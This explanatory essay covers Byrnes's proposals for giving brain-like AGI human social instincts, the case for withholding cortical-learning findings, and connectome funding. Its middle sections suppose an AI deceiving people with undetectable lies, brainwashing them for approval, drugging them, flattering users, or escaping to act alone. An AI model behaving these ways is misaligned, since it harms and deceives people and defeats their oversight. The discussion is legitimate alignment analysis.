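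Byrnes is inclined to tune a machine's detectors to people rather than animals, and to rely on people to want animals treated well. He says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice, but that does little to help farm animals. Tuning the detectors to faces and voices could also leave out beings that have neither, such as a conscious computer program or a human mind copied onto a computer.

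### Whether honesty survives when nobody can catch a lie

Byrnes was undecided for a long time about whether good conduct depends on people having roughly equal power, and *Notes* presents the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own experience. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could detect, so this fear would no longer stop it from lying. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it more. On this view, approval reward helps people of similar power cooperate because they can catch and shame one another, but it won't make a superintelligence treat people well.

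The optimist replies that some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and they can't be planning to manipulate a character who doesn't exist. The pessimist answers that this kind of pride still needs occasional support from actually winning approval and getting caught. People can go badly wrong in isolation or when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist mentions that Lee Kuan Yew held great though not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed pretty sane and humble. If people do need an occasional check, a builder might find out why and design a machine that doesn't need one.

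The optimist then argues that Byrnes's fear of getting caught in a lie is mainly a fear of failing to be the honest and correct person he takes pride in being. Byrnes worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, yet he will happily annoy someone by disagreeing in public if he is confident that he is right. Someone who feared only getting caught would be much more dangerous with great power, because they would wait for a plan that was sure to work.

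Byrnes concludes that such pride can persist under an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups. His evidence is thin, because he is describing his own mind and has never had the power to deceive everyone without risk to himself.

A comment under Byrnes's post *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) suggests another way pride could fail. The commenter says they deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional type. They then began to feel proud of acts that benefited themselves, which had almost never happened before, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is one person's account, but an AGI able to edit its own code might change its imagined judge much more easily. Byrnes told another reader of the post that he had "strong concerns" about whether approval reward would work in an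 AGI.

### People outside their societies

Byrnes cites a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, which proposed installing human social instincts in an AGI and then raising it in a loving human family. One of its co-authors no longer accepts the paper's optimistic conclusions and says in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* that he only half endorsed them at the time, as a compromise.

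He gives two reasons in a comment under that post. The instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so an AGI probably won't have them. And even people who do have them are not reliably good outside the particular society that restrains them, and an AGI wouldn't share that society.

He was answering a reader who blamed slavery in North America and the genocide of Native Americans on false beliefs rather than psychopathy. The co-author thinks both contributed, along with ordinary self-interest. Many people with normal social instincts persuade themselves that the victims started it or aren't really human, partly so they can keep seeing themselves as good. Others know better but go along because they fear for their families.

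Byrnes's proposal relies on the machine's wish to think well of itself. This is a serious problem because a person who wants to keep a good self-image can adopt a false belief that excuses their behavior instead of behaving better. A superintelligence should make fewer factual mistakes, but whether a being deserves sympathy is partly a matter of values, so greater knowledge may not stop it from excusing harm by denying that the victim deserves sympathy.

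Byrnes agrees that social pressure is important. *6 reasons* argues that institutions work because roughly 99% of people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. The co-author's post puts the share of people considered sociopathic at 5–10%, so neither figure is precise. If nearly all AGIs had approval reward, they might enforce norms on one another in the same way. But Byrnes expects one superintelligence to become dominant, and it would have no equals to shame it. Approval reward can also make people proud of following bad norms, as it did in slaveholding societies.

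At the end of 2025, Byrnes said his biggest concern about social instincts was probably that they might have the effects we want only in an agent that always runs at human speed, in a human society, with some balance of power. An AGI won't be like a person in every respect, so we can't predict its behavior just by looking at people. Its builders will need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings, and nobody has one.

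### Strong goals and slow change

The pessimist in *Notes* also worries that a machine's strong goals will eventually override its virtues. For example, a machine might want to maximize pleasure but also take pride in following society's norms. It won't drug anyone while the norms forbid it, but it may gradually shift the norms, perhaps without intending to, until they allow it.

The optimist thinks a machine with foresight would notice this pattern and disapprove of it. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead. The optimist also argues that there must be a suitable strength for sympathy reward. Somewhere between so strong that the machine forces pleasure on people and so weak that it has no effect, the reward should do some good without overwhelming everything else. Byrnes now thinks the problem is a real danger but not impossible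 to solve, though he doesn't know the right strength.

A balance between sympathy and pride that works in a weak machine can fail when the machine gets new options. Let w be the strength of the sympathy reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpful chore gives people 5 units of pleasure and takes the machine 1 unit of effort, while drugging them gives 10 units of pleasure but reduces the machine's pride by 4. The machine does the chore if 5w > 1 and drugs people if 10w > 4, so any w between 0.2 and 0.4 gives good behavior. If the machine then invents a drug that gives 1,000 units of pleasure, and the loss of pride stays the same, it will use the drug whenever w is above 0.004. It still needs a w above 0.2 to do the chore, so no setting gives good behavior. The builder could avoid the problem in this example by counting no more than 10 units of pleasure from any act.

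Byrnes also describes a "value drift dilemma". If builders don't lock in a value such as "torture is bad", they can't predict the machine's goals after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they prevent moral growth, and the locked value may break down as the machine's understanding of the world changes. He mostly favors leaving values open, as human societies do, and trusting the machine to protect what matters to it.

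It is unclear how strongly a humanlike machine would protect its values. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons* that a machine with an ordinary goal has a reason to keep that goal, because keeping it makes success more likely. Approval reward mostly gives people no such reason. They are generally content for their values to change if the people they admire would approve. This may make a humanlike machine easier to correct, but also less likely to keep the values its builders wanted.

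### The machine Byrnes would build

To install the drives, a builder would first have to find the machine's concepts for human emotions. Byrnes leans toward having the machine watch a lot of video, then searching its learned model for those concepts and labelling them. The builder would also have to make sure that the machine thinks about people's feelings when it meets people. It could get sympathy reward from video, but approval reward requires people who react to it, perhaps just by talking with it.

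Because training would require conversations with live people, careful builders could fall behind rivals who skip them. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might run 1,000 times faster than a person, fitting 20 years of experience into a week. Thousands of hours of conversation would then take far longer than the rest of its training, unless many copies could talk to different people at once and combine what they learned.

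Builders could choose whom the machine admires, which parents can't do for their teenagers. But if the machine seeks a person's approval, it may learn only to seem honest, because that person reacts to how honest it seems. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from something the machine already enjoys. A man who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers and then take pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, a machine that hates confusion and loves understanding might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being honest and clear itself. Byrnes explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, though he is still unsure how the brain makes the connection.

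His favorite design is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to books and websites, work out how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence, and tell people its conclusions even if they didn't want to hear them. People would then decide what to do. He says "I hate it and expect it to fail", but thinks the other plans are worse.

People might ignore the machine even if it were right. It would do the job badly if it cared too little about the future, but if it cared too much, it might escape and act on its own, and the outcome would then depend on how good its values were. Byrnes tentatively believes there is a safe level of concern between these extremes because some people seem to have it, which again raises the doubt about whether human examples apply to something so powerful.

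### Making an AGI want to obey

A builder could avoid human social instincts and try to make the AGI want to obey its owner or follow the law. Byrnes is currently much more pessimistic about this approach. Builders would give the AGI a desire at one moment and hope it still meant the same thing after the AGI had learned new concepts and invented new technology. An AGI that wanted to follow today's laws, for instance, might see nothing wrong with a harmful technology that no law mentions. Such an AGI's motives would also be unlike those of any agent that has existed, so builders would have little experience to draw on.

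A helpful assistant has a similar problem. Byrnes expects it to flatter people if it wants their immediate approval, and to brainwash them if it wants their eventual approval. A reader of *Notes* suggested making an AI risk-averse instead, so that it would prefer a small, certain payment to a rebellion that might fail. Byrnes answered that such an AI could also prefer the certain reward for telling people what they want to hear over the uncertain reward for honest advice.

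Even a perfectly obedient machine might not care about the people it serves. Conitzer illustrates this with a story in which humans work for ants. The humans kill an anteater and feel deeply satisfied. When the ants later start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know whether they should respond. They carry on with their tasks, not especially troubled as the colonies collapse.

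Safety may not require caring, though. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that a machine's motives can be quite unlike ours if it behaves safely whenever it actually has the chance to do serious harm. This standard is easier to meet than kindness in every conceivable situation. But the essay acknowledges that a machine with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its rules don't exclude, which is also the pessimist's worry about virtues.

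Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both approaches, since builders could combine them. Social instincts might restrain an obedient machine in situations its designers hadn't foreseen, and methods for controlling an AGI could help builders test and correct one with social instincts. Neither approach would prevent someone else from building a ruthless machine. Byrnes expects competition to favor AGIs with looser controls and with selfish rather than generous social instincts.

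## Withholding findings about cortical learning

Some researchers want to slow the discovery of the cortical learning algorithm, which any brain-like AGI would depend on, because nobody can control what motives other developers give their machines. They propose that anyone worried about AGI who works out part of the algorithm should not publish it. Byrnes, who wants cortical understanding to come late, follows this rule himself.

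### What Byrnes has said and done

*“Endgame safety” for AGI*, a 2023 post by Byrnes, describes a conversation he sometimes has with other safety researchers. They ask how he thinks some part of a future AGI will work, and he declines to answer because his opinions are "either wrong or infohazards". An infohazard is true information that could cause harm if it spreads. If Byrnes is right about how the cortex learns, telling people could bring AGI sooner. When the researchers protest that they need the answer for their safety work, he suggests they work on something else until somebody publishes it, or plan for each possible answer.

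Safety researchers can wait for findings about the cortex, because someone is bound to work them out before brain-like AGI exists. But researchers may never understand compassion unless someone sets out to study it. Byrnes therefore publishes his work on social drives and keeps his more detailed ideas about the cortex to himself.

He told readers of his early posts that he had ideas about the cortical algorithm that he hadn't seen in the literature and didn't plan to post or pursue. He once sent a draft to a couple of people as a precaution, and neither saw a problem with it. He also said he would welcome a board to review his riskier posts. The subject embarrassed him because it seemed arrogant to think that blog posts written in his free time could advance the field. He decides whether to publish case by case, finds it stressful, and doesn't expect to ever know whether he chose correctly.

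There is little other evidence of the practice. One reader, who had worked for years in a laboratory that models the cortex, chose not to ask Byrnes why he expects a breakthrough, in case the answer was dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, has long kept some ideas secret, but not specifically ideas about the cortex. Nobody seems to have published a policy on cortical findings or counted the people who withhold them. Withholding is hard to detect, so the practice may be more common than it looks, or it may be limited to Byrnes and a few sympathetic readers.

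### Why one person's silence is different from one person's publication

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper that distinguishes harmful data, such as the genome of a deadly virus, from harmful ideas, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A journal can leave harmful data out of a paper and still report the result. A cortical learning rule might be short enough to state in a sentence, so a paper without it would have little left to report. Bostrom also warns that merely drawing attention to a subject can cause harm. For example, a researcher who announces that they know something dangerous about one layer of the cortex shows others where to look for it.

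Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a further problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose ten neuroscientists independently discover the same learning rule, and publishing it would be a mistake. If each has a 10% chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The rule stays secret only if all ten judge correctly. Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that people in this position should be more reluctant to act than their own judgement suggests, and should give weight to what the others would decide.

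The unilateralist's curse hardly applies to withholding a finding. If publishing would be good and one of ten researchers wrongly keeps quiet, the other nine can still publish. The finding stays secret only if all ten make the same mistake. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the probability is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If only one person has the idea, their silence does keep it from everyone, but the curse doesn't arise because there is no group. In practice, a discoverer can't tell which situation they are in, because they wouldn't know about colleagues who found the learning rule earlier and kept quiet.

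In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. They consider whether the misusers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can apply it, and whether defenders can find a remedy and spread it. Developers often patch a software flaw after it is published, but publishing a cortical learning rule would not produce a safe reward function, and AI companies could start testing the rule at once. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, a cortical finding therefore looks riskier to publish than most software flaws, although they wrote about misuse and Byrnes mostly fears an accident by well-meaning developers.

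### What the delay is worth

Suppose Ines, an invented researcher, thinks she has discovered how the cortex decides which connections to change. She assumes a 60% chance that someone else will publish the idea within a year, and the same chance in each later year if nobody has. If rediscovery is equally likely at any moment and p is the yearly chance, the average wait in months is

−12 / ln(1 − p),

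which comes to about 13 months.

Suppose a researcher withholds an idea about the cortex for 13 months. Most such ideas are wrong, so we can give hers a 10% chance of being right. If it is right, suppose each month of silence delays AGI by half a month, because other obstacles would have taken up some of the time anyway. The average delay is then 13 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.65 months. If 100 people work on making this kind of AI safe, they gain 65 person-months of research. But if publishing would, on average, have helped them as much as three extra colleagues, they lose 39 person-months over the 13 months.

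| Chance that someone else publishes within a year | Average wait | Average delay to AGI | Safety research gained | Safety research lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54 months | 82 days | 269 person-months | 161 person-months |
| 60% | 13 months | 20 days | 65 person-months | 39 person-months |
| 90% | 5 months | 8 days | 26 person-months | 16 person-months |

The gains and losses from withholding both grow with the wait, so the chance of rediscovery changes how much is at stake but not which choice is better. With these numbers, Ines should keep quiet unless publishing would help as much as five extra researchers. A one-off loss doesn't grow with the wait, so when there is one, the chance of rediscovery can change which choice is better. If keeping quiet did damage worth 15 person-months to her reputation, it would still be the better choice at a 60% chance of rediscovery but not at 90%.

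The biggest drawback of withholding a finding may be that other researchers can't criticize it. Ines's idea has a 90% chance of being wrong. If it is, publishing it would do little to speed up AGI, and a critic might save her from building years of safety work on it. Secrecy also makes forecasts hard to check. A researcher who expects someone to understand the cortex soon, partly because of ideas they won't reveal, is asking readers to trust them, and readers who don't already do so may suspect that the ideas don't exist.

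Withholding findings could also harm patients. Someone recovering from a stroke depends on what the surviving cortex can relearn, and a theory of cortical learning might suggest better treatment. It might also help researchers understand epilepsy or learning disabilities. Nobody seems to have estimated how much a delay would harm patients, and the table does not include this harm.

The value of the delay itself is also disputed. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. When he considers only the interests of existing people, the best course in many of his models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Withholding cortical findings would instead slow progress to AGI. His result depends heavily on leaving out future generations, who would lose the most in a catastrophe.

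*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a 2023 post, mocks the fear that almost any work connected with AI might bring AGI sooner. Its author told Byrnes that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about this and asked only how to reduce the risk from AI. Byrnes replied that more time for research is one way to reduce the risk, and that some research speeds up AGI a great deal while doing almost nothing for safety. He agreed that caution has real drawbacks, and thinks judging each case is better than always holding back or never doing so.

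Secrecy can also leave power with whoever holds the secret. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* raises the fear that the leaders of a secret project could use their AGI to take over a government, though its author used to think openness about AGI was bad because it would cause a race. Byrnes sees a benefit in one company keeping a discovery from its competitors, because the company could then slow down and its safety team could still use the knowledge. This works only if the company does slow down.

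### Nuclear fission and bird flu

Physicists tried to withhold findings voluntarily after the discovery of nuclear fission. In February 1939, Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in several countries not to publish on whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published in March and again in April. This one refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would lead us to expect. The American groups then published too, and within days of the second Paris paper, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about nuclear energy and explosives.

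A second attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940, after war had begun in Europe, Gregory Breit organised a committee to review American papers on fission, and journal editors cooperated. Fermi also withheld his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. A German measurement in 1941 got this wrong, probably because of impurities, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. It never produced a working reactor, though historians disagree about how much the graphite error mattered. But the silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

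The dispute over bird flu ended in full publication. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. That December, an American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials could not find a practical way to give those details only to the scientists who needed them, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing everything. The board approved revised versions in March 2012, Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both papers appeared by the end of June, after a delay of about half a year. Flu researchers stopped such experiments for a year, and the American government introduced a policy for reviewing similar research.

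A finding about cortical learning would be harder to withhold than the fission or flu results. Few laboratories could do those experiments, and anyone could see why a bomb or a pandemic was dangerous. Thousands of people study the cortex, and most of them would regard a paper on how its connections change as ordinary neuroscience. The war also helped persuade physicists to withhold fission results in 1940.

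### Whether the ideas would come out anyway

Some groups are looking for the cortical algorithm on purpose. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the company Flourish wants to build brain-inspired AI that uses much less power than language models. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reports in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) that one of Flourish's neuroscientists wants to collect data to help discover the brain's core algorithm. Neuroscientists who withhold their findings also can't stop engineers from finding the algorithm without studying brains.

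But even a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes discusses the objection that someone would already have found a much more powerful kind of AI if one existed. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that were possible many years earlier, but simple inventions can come late, as wheeled suitcases and a recent redesign of the baseball bat did. If the cortical algorithm is like these, the 20% row of the table may be closer to the truth than the 90% row.

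Most neuroscientists could not easily withhold their findings, because doctoral students need publications to get jobs and many funders require researchers to share their data. Benson-Tilsen thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI considerably, though not forever, by making people afraid or ashamed to share ideas about it. Byrnes considers this extraordinarily unlikely. He points out that basic research is still legal everywhere even when it might make uranium enrichment cheap, and that American export controls on an algorithm failed in practice and then in court. He adds that many people working on the most dangerous new kinds of AI believe they are making AI safer, so they would not think a norm of silence applied to them.

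### Separating learning from drives

The proposal also requires people to distinguish dangerous findings about the cortex from useful findings about drives. Byrnes's own theory of compassion shows why this is difficult. To explain why sympathy doesn't fade, he has to say what trains the brain's predictors, when they stop learning and how the brainstem directs attention. These are facts about learning, though they are far from a complete algorithm for the cortex.

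Benson-Tilsen has a deeper objection. He agrees that research on reward functions is probably safe to publish because it doesn't explain how intelligence works, but he expects it to fail for the same reason. A very intelligent mind may change itself, and he thinks that without such an explanation nobody can understand which values would survive the change. Byrnes replies that we don't demand such an understanding of future generations, who will also learn things we can't imagine, and that he would settle for a machine with a good disposition. Benson-Tilsen answers that we know roughly what values our descendants will have because they will be human, but we have no such assurance about a newly designed mind.

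If Benson-Tilsen is right, researchers can't withhold everything about learning and still solve the safety problem. He accepts this, and puts more hope in delaying AGI and finding ways to increase human intelligence.

### Whether brain emulation would leak the algorithm

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that behaves like a particular person over long periods, including by learning. Some people hope to create one before any other AGI, because it would start out with human values. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a true emulation would probably be worth its risks. He opposes the research because a project would first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of one neuron or a working patch of cortex. AI companies could combine these parts with ordinary machine learning to build a more capable machine that was not a person. He thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the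 problem would make the world more dangerous, and that most projects that made progress would stop in that range.

He doesn't expect secrecy to solve this. The work would take many people many years, and some would leave and take their methods with them. A project could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but he thinks it would soon need simplified models and machine learning to fill the gaps in its data.

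*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, supports part of this argument. It distinguishes scanning a brain from finding the rules by which its neurons respond and change. Most current work leaves out the rules for lasting change, which the memo identifies as the critical uncertainty. The resulting emulations can't form new memories and might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. To find these rules, researchers would need many measurements of how each type of neuron changes after particular inputs, the same data a theorist of cortical learning would want. An emulation project could therefore avoid the most dangerous knowledge only by building an emulation that doesn't learn.

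According to the memo, there may also be little left to leak if AGI arrives by another route before human brain emulation. Expert forecasts put emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and usually refer to a simulation that lasts a few seconds.

One commenter doubted that a detailed copy of a brain would reveal an algorithm, since researchers can already record every activation in a language model and still don't understand how it thinks. Benson-Tilsen's argument doesn't require anyone to understand the copy, because a company could enlarge the cortex of an emulated mouse and train it further. Byrnes finds emulation without understanding impractical. He points out that even the fastest computer can't run the 1972 game *Pong* at normal speed by simulating the individual transistors in its chips. If he is right, a successful project would require understanding the brain's algorithms, which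 strengthens Benson-Tilsen's conclusion. Byrnes agrees with him about projects that aim to emulate a person.

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree about projects that only map wiring. Byrnes thinks a connectome would add little to what thousands of studies have already revealed about the cortex, because it records what an animal has learned, not how it learns. He gives the risk of speeding up AGI heavy but not unlimited weight, and accepts a small risk in exchange for knowledge of the brain's innate drives. Benson-Tilsen compares such trade-offs to a used-car lot, where a good deal probably exists but the buyer can't tell which car it is. Byrnes pointed out that Benson-Tilsen's own paper on logical uncertainty would fail such a strict standard. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and said that in hindsight he probably shouldn't have published it.

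Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree partly because they forecast different timelines for AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely to take over 20 years than under 20, so he sees more time that could be lost. Using numbers chosen only for illustration, he says he would not shorten a 30-year pause by two years for a 0.1% better chance of solving the safety problem within ten years. Byrnes thinks the chance that AGI takes more than 20 years is somewhat below half. He also thinks slow projects should start now, since even people with enhanced intelligence would need the data.

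## Funding research on the hypothalamus and brainstem

Funding research on innate drives is easier to organise than withholding findings about the cortex. One funder can start without anyone else's agreement, whereas withholding works only if nearly everyone who makes such findings keeps quiet. Funding could also help researchers understand the social instincts sooner, even if nobody slows down work on the cortex.

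### Changing the order of discovery

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people probably can't prevent a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He called this differential technological development. For example, governments could speed up work on vaccines and disease detectors while trying to delay biological weapons. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* finds an early precedent in ancient China, where followers of Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical.

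In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues used the idea to advise governments and research funders to advance technologies that make a risky technology safer, protect people from it, or replace it with something less risky, as low-emission energy replaces coal. Following this advice requires foreseeing which technologies will reduce risk and being able to change when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

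Knowledge of human drives would make AI safer only if its developers used it. A company that rewarded its AI only for profit would be just as dangerous after neuroscientists had explained compassion. Research on drives is therefore worth most if the leading developers want to use the results or are legally required to.

A funder also has to consider whether the research would speed up work on the cortex. In the invented timetable used earlier, AGI arrives in 2038 and someone understands the social instincts in 2050. Suppose a research program brings that understanding forward by eight years and AGI by one. The gap shrinks from twelve years to five, though everyone working on other parts of AI safety has one year less before AGI. If the program brings both forward by three years, the gap stays at twelve years and AGI arrives sooner.

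### What a wiring map would record

Byrnes bases his case for connectomes on the difference between learned and innate wiring. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal learned. Inferring the cortex's learning algorithm from that map would be like inferring an image classifier's training code from its trained weights, which give only indirect evidence about it.

A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would record innate rules. If cells that respond to a face connect to cells that raise alertness, that connection is part of a drive, and most members of the species should have it.

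Neuroscientists already trace such connections by injecting a dye or a virus that travels along nerve fibres, then slicing the brain to see where it went. Each injection covers only one spot. Byrnes has read probably hundreds of these studies and says he would happily give up 20 brain-scanning papers for one of them. With a connectome, he could look up the connections of every cell group, including those nobody has had a medical reason to study.

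Byrnes's argument assumes that wiring is mostly innate in the hypothalamus and brainstem and mostly learned in regions such as the cortex. Maps of that wiring could help check this. Two mice of the same inbred strain have nearly identical genes, so if Byrnes is right, the connections between their cell types should match in the hypothalamus, and individual synapses should differ much more in the cortex. A mismatch in the cortex would be weaker evidence than a match in the hypothalamus, because brains also differ by chance.

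### Five brains for 150 million dollars

Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who runs the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio, set out a detailed plan for such maps in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, which the think tank IFP published in August 2025. They point out that developers train today's language models partly on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which shape outward behavior but may not change a model's hidden goals. Deep structures in the mammalian brain send several, sometimes competing, reward signals and push many species toward bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has a full wiring diagram of these structures for any mammal.

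Marblestone and Payne want Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. The money would fund a "focused research organization", a nonprofit that hires a full-time team to build one thing and then closes. They argue that companies won't pay for a map that anyone can use, and that a university laboratory can't keep dozens of engineers on one project for five years. About $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million for staff, supplies and computing.

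They describe the plan as covering five species, but they list five brains from four species: a male and a female mouse; a prairie vole, which forms pair bonds; a tree shrew, which is territorial and more closely related to primates than the others are; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in colonies with a breeding queen, somewhat like ants.

| Year | What the team would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes, tested sample preparation and a pilot map of 10 cubic millimetres |
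| 2 | A complete male mouse connectome, labelled with cell types and the main neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Labels for the reward circuits, and an online viewer that AI laboratories can search |
| 4 | Three more species, and a public event where alignment researchers hunt for steering circuits |
| 5 | Final data, a facility open to outside users, and a workshop with government agencies |

The schedule gives no date for the female mouse, and it is also very fast. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so the first-year pilot would cover 2% of it, and the team would then have to map fifty times as much within a year. In 2023 a software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of the fruit fly's brain told Byrnes that a whole mouse connectome might be possible in roughly a decade, and called even that estimate somewhat optimistic.

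Prairie voles and naked mole-rats are more useful for finding circuits than for finding motives to copy. Prairie voles attack strangers, and naked mole-rats are often violent toward members of other colonies. But a cell group with connections in the vole that the mouse lacks is a good place to look for the basis of pair bonding.

If researchers study only one brain per species, they can't easily tell differences between species from differences between individuals. This problem is serious in the cortex, where two voles could differ because of their experiences, but less so in the hypothalamus if its wiring is as innate as Byrnes thinks. Studying a second vole might therefore be more useful than adding a fourth species.

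Nobody seems to have funded the initiative in the 16 months since the proposal appeared.

### Who else pays for brain maps

E11 Bio is trying to make connectomes, which are maps of a brain's wiring, cheaper. E11 Bio (2024) calculated that a mouse brain is about 6,500 times larger than a fly's, and that mapping one with electron microscopes would cost more than the Human Genome Project did. Much of the expense is proofreading, because software that follows a nerve fibre through thousands of images sometimes loses it or jumps to a neighbour, and people have to find the mistakes. Marblestone and Payne think new methods could soon bring the price of a connectome down to about $30 million.

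The organisation's solution is to give each neuron a barcode by having it make a random combination of added proteins. Researchers stain the proteins and photograph them after swelling the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve fine detail. If the software loses a fibre, it can search for a piece with the same combination on the other side of the gap. Twenty proteins, each present or absent, give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A mouse has tens of millions of neurons, so many would share a barcode, but the software only has to distinguish the few fibres near the gap.

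In *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) reported that the barcodes made tracing more accurate in a pilot study of mouse hippocampus. They released the method and the data. The hippocampus is part of Byrnes's learning subsystem, so the pilot did not add to what we know about drives.

The largest public funder of this work is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its program for mapping connections across whole brains, described in *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, should run for about ten years, and one of its current calls has a deadline in February 2027. NIH wants to develop methods that work in species from mice to humans, mainly to understand and treat brain disease. The program could produce the maps Byrnes wants even if nobody at NIH shares his reasons for wanting them.

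Public money is less secure than these plans suggest. In *The BRAIN Initiative*, Miller, Chen and colleagues (2024) protested against a 40% cut to the initiative, which includes BRAIN CONNECTS. Several of the neuroscientists who signed the article study social behavior in rodents, so the cut threatened research on drives as well as on the cortex.

Private foundations pay for smaller projects. Justus Kebschull has a Packard fellowship to compare the brains of many vertebrates (Packard Foundation, *Justus Kebschull*). He maps the connections of millions of neurons by DNA sequencing, which avoids tracing every fibre through a stack of images. He hopes to find which circuits evolution kept and which it reused. Marblestone and Payne hope to learn something similar from their five brains.

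### The money behind cortical research

Much larger sums are going to research on how the brain perceives, learns and reasons. For example, the Astera Institute, co-founded by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience program under Doris Tsao (Astera, 2025). Tsao is known for her work on how the brain recognizes faces, and was among the neuroscientists who protested against the BRAIN cut. Her team will record from many neurons at once, look for the basic units from which the brain builds its picture of the world, and test their ideas by creating artificial patterns of activity in the brain.

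Two months later, McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced over $1 billion for the next ten years. George came from Google DeepMind and had earlier helped develop a theory of the neocortex at Numenta, which Hawkins co-founded. It isn't clear whether the $1 billion includes the $600 million.

McCaleb does care about safety. He says nobody yet knows how to build systems whose goals stay in line with human values in new circumstances, and he expects brain-inspired systems to be more naturally aligned with how people think. Byrnes would reply that a machine can think like a person without wanting what people want. Neither announcement mentions the hypothalamus, the brainstem or social instincts. The research questions in Astera's *Neuro-AI* include how an agent works out which of its actions earned a reward, but not what the reward should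 be. They also include what engineers can learn from the structure of the neocortex about building systems that need little data.

Astera also funds Byrnes's research on the drives, but one person's work can take up only a tiny share of a billion dollars. The institute promises to publish openly, the opposite of Byrnes's policy on cortical findings. McCaleb argues that spreading insights serves progress on AGI better than "locking insights away".

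The startup Flourish has raised a further $500 million, about a fifth of it from the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE, citing Wired. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who led the creation of Internet Explorer, founded the company with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. They are building a laboratory to study cortical columns and reportedly expect a breakthrough within five years. Simplify's *Flourish AI* quotes Jacob Vogelstein, whose investment firm co-founded the company, as saying it is "looking for the algorithms underlying intelligence".

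Astera and Flourish together have between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, depending on whether Astera's two announcements overlap. That is 10 to 14 times what Marblestone and Payne asked for and have apparently not received. The comparison leaves out ordinary university research on both learning and drives, and some of Tsao's tools may help people who study drives. It still supports Byrnes's impression that talent and money go mainly to the learning subsystem. Profit may be part of the reason, since a better learning algorithm could make its owner a fortune and there is no obvious way to make money from knowing how guilt works.

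### Whether maps also help the cortical side

Flourish is an awkward case for Byrnes because it relies on connectomics, a technology he wants to advance. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that the company uses connectomics to design new kinds of AI. Its founders plan to buy electron microscopes, which cost millions of dollars each, so they evidently believe more maps of the cortex will help.

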